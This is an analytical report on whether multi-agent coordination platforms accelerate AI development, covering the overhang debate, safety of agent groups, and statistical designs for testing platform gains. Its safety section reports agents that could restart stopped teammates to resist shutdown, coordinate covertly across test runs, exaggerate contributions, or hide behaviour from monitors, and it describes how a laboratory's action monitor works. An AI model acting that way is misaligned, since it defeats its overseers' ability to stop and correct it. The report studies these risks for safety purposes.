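Suppose a laboratory works at speed 1.0 with its old model and old platform, and at 1.9 with its new model and new platform. The old model on the new platform might have given 1.1 or 1.7, so the platform alone might have added 0.1 or 0.7 of the total increase of 0.9. The laboratory can't tell which from the before-and-after figures, and it has no reason to make its staff use an obsolete model for six months to find out.

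The indirect evidence somewhat favours the models over the platforms as the main source of the speedup. Staff reported twice the productivity gain after moving, within months, from Mythos 5 to a newer model. METR also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, though it saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. The platforms' share of the speedup could then grow, because a laboratory that hands whole projects to agents needs a coordination platform much more than a researcher with one capable assistant does.

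A platform has directly sped up AI development in one well-documented case. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to generate changes to code, tests each version automatically, and puts the best ones into later prompts for the models to build on. It made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind also tested partial versions of the system on two other problems. Results got worse without the loop that reuses earlier programs and also with only a small model, so the platform and the model both mattered, at least on those problems.

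AlphaEvolve shows that premise 3 can be true when a computer can score every attempt. It also gives an idea of the size of the speedup. A 1% saving on a frontier training run is worth a lot of money but brings the finish date forward by perhaps a day or two.

### Whether laboratories would have built it anyway

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for its own use. Anyone building a platform outside the leading laboratories should ask what it would add to the ones those laboratories already have.

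There is a strong case that a platform built outside the laboratories would add little to AI development. The laboratories run tens of thousands of agents a day on their own software, using models that nobody else has. They can also train a model and its harness to fit each other. Outsiders usually learn about a new model when it goes on sale, and by then the laboratory's staff may have worked with it for months.

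How much time a laboratory gains from an outsider's platform depends on how long it would have taken to build an equivalent itself. Suppose an outsider releases the platform from the table that makes researchers 10% faster, and the laboratory would otherwise have built its equal four months later. The laboratory gains between 1.8% and 4.2% of four months, or two to five days. The gain is zero if the laboratory already has something as good, but if it would never have thought of the idea, the gain continues for as long as the idea stays useful.

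This calculation covers only the platform's direct use in AI research. An outside platform can also speed up AI development by making models more useful to people outside AI research. Multi-agent systems use a lot of tokens, and the model's developer can spend the revenue on chips and training. The demand may also attract more investment. But the laboratories now sell popular platforms themselves. The Next Web reports that Claude Code alone accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. A new outside platform would probably take many of its customers from products like Claude Code, so only part of its token use would be additional.

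Open-source release matters more for companies behind the leaders. Within weeks of Google DeepMind describing AlphaEvolve, an independent developer published an open-source version, OpenEvolve. Followers who use such software can skip work that the leaders had to do. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company redacted so much of METR's report because the details are commercially sensitive and because publishing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

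So at least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, believes it knows methods that its rivals don't. If it is right, an outsider who independently found and published one of those methods could help the rivals considerably without helping Anthropic.

One person's decision not to build a platform might not slow AI development, because the people and computing power could go to other projects. In a similar case, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August. According to its figures, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. This suggests that when one line of research shrinks, others quickly expand to fill the gap, though the figures cover a single week at a single company, and computing power moves between projects more easily than people do.

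For a typical outside platform, then, premise 4 is doubtful when applied to the leading laboratories and more plausible when applied to their followers. It is most plausible when the builder publishes a new idea, which is also when the case for calling the work research is strongest.

### The dispute over overhang

Some people accept that work on agents speeds up AI and still think it could be good for safety. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that faster progress on language-model agents was roughly neutral and perhaps positive. His main reason was overhang, the capability that existing models could deliver with better software around them.

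At the time, companies were spending billions of dollars on training models and very little on agents, so many easy improvements to agents remained. Christiano compared them to dry tinder. Once agents became valuable, investment would rise sharply and people would make all those improvements within a short time, using much stronger models. Making some of them early leaves fewer for later, so progress is faster at first but slower when models are more dangerous and an extra month of preparation is worth more.

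Suppose, for example, that better software doubles the length of task that any model can handle. If people build it when models can manage 10 minutes of work, models jump to 20 minutes. If nobody builds it until models can manage a month of work, they jump to two months, which could come as a surprise.

Christiano's second reason was that agents of this kind are easier to supervise. They break a task into steps that people can follow, write down their reasoning in ordinary language, and use tools designed for humans. He considered this much safer than a system trained end to end to get results by whatever internal process works. But he also expected better agents to attract investment and leave less time to prepare, and he advised against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

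One critic replied that there was hardly any overhang to reduce. He had looked for a natural task on which handing parts of a problem to separate subprocesses worked better than a good prompt, and hadn't found one. Another commenter offered the example of Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that did worse when its developers removed parts of its scaffold. Christiano himself estimated about a 50% chance that splitting problems up this way would obviously improve performance as much as step-by-step reasoning had.

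Three years later, there is evidence for both sides. Splitting a reasoning problem among several agents has mostly failed to beat using one agent with the same budget, which supports the critic. But OpenAI showed that overhangs do exist when it nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

The critic also expected companies to replace hand-built scaffolds with training, and Moonshot's trained orchestrator is an early example. This weakens Christiano's argument about supervision, because agents that learn to coordinate through reinforcement learning may not keep their messages readable, particularly if training rewards them for using fewer tokens.

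An overhang can also return, because the next model may have unused abilities of its own. Work on platforms today removes the current overhang, but it helps with later ones only if the improvements carry over to new models. Methods for managing context seem to carry over better than hand-written roles.

The argument also depended on people investing little in agents, but investment has since grown. At OpenAI, one researcher in ten now uses more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, and all the leading companies sell agent products. Much of the overhang is already gone, so one more platform removes less of it than it would have in 2023, though it probably also speeds up AI development less.

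### The worry that scaffolds spread

The opposing view is that these improvements are harder to control because they are cheap. Only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run, and governments can at least try to track the chips. But a small team can write a new scaffold, and anyone with the code can copy it. It also works on models already released, including open-weight models, which nobody can recall. If someone published a scaffold that made existing open models far more dangerous, it would be too late to delay the release of those models.

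People who hold this view consider hidden gains from software worse than gains from training because nobody can plan for them. Christiano would agree that hidden gains are dangerous, but he disagrees with them about what to do, and much of the disagreement is over whether to publish scaffolds. A company can find out how much overhang there is by building the best scaffold it can and testing the model inside it before release, without sharing the scaffold with anyone else. Publishing the code uses up the overhang faster but also gives the scaffold to everyone, including people who would not have built it themselves.

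This suggests treating the measurement of platforms differently from their release. Measuring how much a platform adds to a model's capability gives developers and governments a warning, and they get most of the benefit from the result alone. Releasing a better general-purpose platform gives them the same warning but also makes the added capability available.

### Whether faster progress is worse

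Not everyone accepts that faster AI progress is bad, an assumption behind much of this dispute. OpenAI argues that cheaper and better AI would benefit people everywhere, and that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. But it says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers from the acceleration and called on companies to slow down voluntarily.

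A general speed-up doesn't have to put safety research behind. If agents double the pace of both safety and capability research, researchers will have done as much safety work by the time a given model arrives as they would have otherwise. But laws, inspections and public debate don't speed up with the research. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, AI will advance twice as far in that time as it would have without the agents.

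Safety research may speed up less than capability research, because capability research has more automatic scores for agents to work towards and gets more resources from companies. Mint reports that in one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Safety's share was higher, about 12%, in the research that AI itself was driving.

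The speed-up may already have reached levels at which Anthropic had said it would take extra precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the November findings show that Anthropic has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to say exactly how much. He has promised a report in which Anthropic will compare its progress with its policy.

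For someone deciding whether to build a platform, the general dispute matters less than how much their own project would speed up AI development. Even a person who believes every month of delay is valuable should care whether that speedup is two days or two months.

### Groups of agents as a safety problem

Platforms also matter for safety, whether or not they speed up AI development. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, or lack a good property that they all have. He cites work showing that agents can each be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown, while the group is not. For example, each agent might stop when told to but also have instructions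 to restart any teammate that stops.

The concern is no longer hypothetical, since several security incidents in 2026 involved agents that had coordinated without permission.

Current tests rarely look for such problems. Anderson finds only two exceptions in the system cards that companies publish with new models: some basic tests of group abilities in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. A test of one agent might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour, but it can't show how that behaviour would spread through a group or what the group could then do.

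Anderson's claim that groups gain new abilities should be treated as cautiously as other claims for coordination. He acknowledges that in Anthropic's search for software flaws, the group and the separate agents found similar numbers of flaws per token in the core code. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where it helps to act before the defenders respond and where agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for. That is plausible, but no controlled experiment has confirmed it. His claim that testing neglects groups doesn't depend on new abilities, because even a group that is only faster than its members could do more harm before anyone stepped in.

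Anderson also worries that thousands of copies of a model could make correlated mistakes at once. A monitor built on the same model could fail with them, so he recommends monitors from a different family of models.

Training agents to work together creates new problems. Agents trained to obey an orchestrator may defer too readily to a group that has gone wrong, while agents trained to resist manipulation by others may hold on to their own goals too firmly and become harder to correct. Rewarding each agent for its share of a result may teach agents to exaggerate their contributions or hide their work from teammates. Anderson doubts that using another model to monitor for bad behaviour would solve this, because agents that still gain from the behaviour would be under pressure to learn to hide it.

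A platform is a natural place to work on these problems because messages, permissions and shared files all pass through it. Anthropic checks every action its internal agents propose before they carry it out. In August, its monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. The platform makes monitoring on this scale possible, but because people review so few transcripts, the company relies almost entirely on AI to do it.

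Some of this safety work would also make agents more capable. An engineer can use a log to find which agent misled the others and fix a team that keeps failing, and a good test of what groups of agents can do requires a platform on which they can perform well. Other safety features, such as spending limits, a reliable way to stop every agent at once, or monitors that run on a different model, do much less to improve capability. A platform builder who worries about speeding up AI could start with those.

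## What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could test each disputed factual claim about coordination platforms with existing methods. The table describes one test for each claim. "Independent copies" are instances of the same model that never read each other's output.

| Dispute | What varies | What stays fixed | What to measure | Result that favours platforms | Result that favours sceptics |
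|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain beyond computation | Whether instances read each other's output | Model, tools, declared resources | Share of tasks solved | The team beats copies that had at least as many resources | Copies with no more resources do as well |
| Generality | Platform or independent copies | Model, budget, platform code | Gain on each of 12 kinds of task | Gains on ten or more kinds, including some new to the builders | Gains on only a few kinds |
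| Durability | The model | Platform code, budget | Gain with each new model, on old tasks and harder ones | The gain persists on harder tasks | The gain falls to almost nothing on both |
| Effect on AI development | Which research teams have the platform | Model, token budget | Finished projects of a set quality | Teams with the platform finish more | Both groups finish about as many |

### A gain beyond extra computation

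The PACE procedure, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used for the debate experiment described earlier, suits the first test. Suppose the platform is an orchestrator with five subagents, and the task is a large set of web-research questions with known answers. The tester would then take these steps:

1. Fix the questions, the model and the tools, and give the team and the independent copies the same ones. If the team has a program that checks answers, the copies get it too.
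2. Before seeing any results, declare which resources the two sides will match on, such as total tokens and tool calls. Log all six of PACE's resources anyway, and mark any that nobody measured as missing.
3. Choose the number of copies to suit the claim. To credit the team with a gain, the copies must use at least as much of every declared resource as the team does. To rule a gain out, they must use no more than the team.
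4. Plot the accuracy of a vote among the copies against the tokens they use, and read off the accuracy at the team's token count. The team's score minus this figure is the estimated gain.
5. Redraw the set of questions at random many times and recalculate the gain each time, which gives a margin of error.
6. Run the team again with irrelevant messages, as in the placebo debate.

If the team beats the copies but does no better with real messages than with irrelevant ones, the agents probably gained from the extra reading and rethinking rather than from what they told each other. The irrelevant messages should match the real ones in token count. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile test, they matched in character count, but the control used 48% more tokens than the real debate.

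The copies also have to be independent. Anderson cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, so testers would need to give each copy its own accounts and no shared place to write.

Builders can also fool themselves by trying many arrangements and reporting the best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 arrangements, none of which had a real advantage. A test that didn't account for this search found a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a stricter version.

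For research reports and other tasks where voting doesn't work, one more model call can combine all the independent drafts into a final version. That call is itself a simple form of communication, so the test then measures what several rounds of discussion add beyond that single step.

Anyone who has already run a debate can compare its result with a vote of the agents' first-round answers, which requires no extra model calls. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, stopping after the first round and taking a vote would have saved 78.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 5.1 to a gain of 3.4. Because the vote uses far fewer tokens than the debate, this comparison can only rule out a gain from debate, not confirm one.

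### How many tasks a test needs

Most tests of platforms have been too small to detect a modest gain. Suppose a single agent solves about half the tasks and the platform adds 3 percentage points. Testers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If each side gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per side is

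*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and δ is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With both rates near 0.5 and δ = 0.03, this gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 tasks per side. Halving the difference to 1.5 points would quadruple the number.

Fewer tasks are needed if both sides attempt the same ones. With separate sets, one side may get easier tasks by luck, but with a shared set, task difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing because it improves precision without adding tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*). Here that is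 0.25, compared with 0.5 for separate sets, so about 2,180 tasks are enough.

Tests of agents may need more tasks than that. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports 200 paired runs for each of three comparisons between coordination setups. In one comparison, the first setup won 34, lost 24 and tied 142. These counts imply a variance of 0.29, and the other two comparisons imply 0.30 and 0.37. Variances in this range raise the requirement to between 2,500 and 3,200 tasks. An 18-point advantage in one batch of runs disappeared in the next.

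Repeated runs help too, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs, even though nothing had changed. Averaging several runs removes much of this noise, but not the noise from the choice of tasks.

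The next table gives the smallest gain that a paired test would detect with 80% power. It assumes a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.20 comes from differences between runs and 0.05 from the choice of tasks. Wang's results on a mathematics test suggest roughly this split, but it may be optimistic for platforms because their effect varies a lot between tasks.

| Number of tasks | One run per side | Ten runs per side |
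|---|---|---|
| 2,180 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 7.4 points |
| 20 (Kim and colleagues' sample of SWE-bench Verified) | 31 points | 17 points |

Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Running every SWE-bench Verified task ten times on each side of a comparison is almost enough to detect a 3-point gain, but it takes 10,000 runs in total.

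*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a more encouraging calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues, that about nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. That figure accounts only for the noise between runs, so it is enough to support a claim about those 500 tasks but too low for one about software repair in general.

Related tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. CooperBench's 652 tasks, for example, come from only 12 software libraries. Miller found that ignoring such grouping can make the margin of error look a third of its true size.

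Large gains take far fewer tasks to detect: a paired test would need only about 25 for the 28-point improvement that Kim and colleagues measured on financial analysis. The shortage of tasks matters most for small gains and for the very long projects that supporters of platforms care about. Running 2,180 projects at the price of Carlini's compiler would cost nearly $44 million for one side of the comparison.

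### Generality

To test generality, researchers would freeze a platform's code and prompts and compare it with copies of the same agents working independently on many unrelated kinds of task, such as repairing software, proving theorems, planning deliveries and editing prose. The number of kinds matters as much as the number of tasks. A platform with no general advantage, equally likely to win or lose on each kind, would win on every kind in a test of four about 6% of the time, but on ten or more in a test of twelve only about 2% of the time.

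People outside the project should write at least half of these tasks after the builders have frozen the code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is a useful example to follow. It gave agents questions from AI research that was not yet public and had experts grade the results. It changed the scaffold only in ways that would help with machine-learning research generally. For a platform meant to be general, the equivalent rule would allow only repairs that help with every kind of task, such as fixing a crash.

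Orogat and colleagues have done part of this in their comparison of frameworks, where the overall memory score ranged from 6.1% to 23.8%. Framework choices raised planning accuracy by as much as 15% and lowered it by as much as 30%. But memory and planning are only parts of agents' work, so the results don't show whether one framework would help with a dozen different jobs.

The platform should be allowed to choose a single agent instead of a team. It could then match a lone agent on tasks like crafting in Minecraft, where teams did badly. If it beat a lone agent on tasks with many separate parts and matched it on everything else, the platform would be useful and could be left on for every task without hurting performance. Its gain would still be narrow, because it would be limited to tasks with many separate parts.

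### Durability

Researchers could test durability by repeating the first test with the same platform whenever a new model comes out. Companies withdraw old models, as Anthropic did during Kim and colleagues' study, so these tests should include open-weight models, which anyone can keep.

The test needs two sets of tasks. The first stays the same and shows whether new models make the platform unnecessary for old work. For the second, the testers choose harder tasks with each new model, so that a single agent always solves about half. If the gain from using the platform disappears on the first set but persists on the second, the platform is still useful as long as people keep giving AI harder work. If the gain disappears on both, the platform was a stopgap.

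A gain might also shrink because the platform's prompts were written for an older model. To check this, the builders could spend a fixed number of hours adapting a second copy of the platform to each new model. If the adapted copy recovers the gain, coordination still helps, but the platform needs upkeep.

Failing to find a gain is not enough to show that it has disappeared, because a small test can easily miss one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes three safeguards from earlier work on changes in models' output. The first is to compare two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The second is to introduce a change with a known effect and check that the test detects it. The third is to fix in advance the range within which a difference counts as negligible.

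For a platform, that range might be 3 points either way. If the true gain were zero, a paired test would need about 2,380 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain lay within the range. Detecting a 3-point drop in the gain from one model to the next would take about 4,360 tasks, each run four times (with and without the platform, on both models).

### The effect on AI development

A randomised controlled trial would be the best test of whether a platform speeds up AI research. Researchers would choose at random which teams get the platform, so any other differences between the groups would be due to chance. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) draws on trials of this kind for coding assistants, software that writes up medical consultations, and tools that help doctors make decisions.

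The closest precedents are METR's two trials with programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomized whether the developer could use AI on each task. This design was precise enough to put the slowdown mentioned earlier between 2% and 39%.

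The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran agents in the background while doing something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

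A trial of coordination platforms could avoid some of these problems. Everyone would keep the same model and token budget, so nobody would have to work without AI. In the control group, researchers could run as many agents as they liked, but the agents couldn't message each other or read each other's unfinished work. Since time per task means little when agents work in parallel, the trial would count finished projects, and experts would grade them without knowing which group they came from.

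Getting enough teams is a harder problem. Suppose teams differ in output by about 30% (one standard deviation) and the platform makes them 10% more productive. Detecting that would take about 141 teams in each group. If every team spent half the trial with the platform and half without, and the correlation between teams' output in the two halves was 0.5, about 70 teams in total would be enough. But teams might carry over habits and tools from the first half. If a laboratory instead split 40 teams into two equal groups, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 27% or more.

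Spillovers between groups could bias the result in either direction. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. If teams with the platform overload shared reviewers, the control teams slow down and the platform looks better than it is. If the control teams borrow tools that the platform helped to build, the platform looks worse than it is. Assigning whole departments with their own code and reviewers would help, but it would leave even fewer units to compare.

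The laboratories best placed to run this trial also have the most reason to keep it secret. They could still publish a hash of the plan beforehand. A hash is a short code computed from a document's text, and it changes if anyone alters that text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recorded a hash of the PACE experiment's plan before analysing the results. After a laboratory's trial ended, an outside evaluator could check the plan and the data and publish only the effect and its margin of error.

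A short trial might also miss most of the effect. Over eight weeks, the time spent learning a platform could outweigh the gains from using it, and any benefit to the next model would appear months later. A long trial would require both groups to keep using the same model after a better one came out, which few laboratories would accept. Even a perfect trial would measure only how the platform affects the teams that use it, and couldn't show whether the laboratory would soon have built the same thing itself.

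### What no experiment can decide

Some disagreement would remain even if all four tests gave clear results. The line between AI research and software engineering depends on what the definition is for, and a tax office, a journal and a treaty can reasonably draw it in different places. How many kinds of task a gain must cover to count as "general" is also partly a choice.

Experiments can't divide the credit between model and system either. Suppose a laboratory tests an old and a new model, each on an old and a new platform, and gets these scores:

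| | Old platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

The new platform adds 10 points with the old model and 30 with the new one. The new model adds 20 points on the old platform and 40 on the new one. Together they add 50 points, of which 20 appear only when the new model runs on the new platform. Splitting those 20 points equally would credit the platform with 20 points and the model with 30, but that split is a convention, and more data wouldn't make it more correct.
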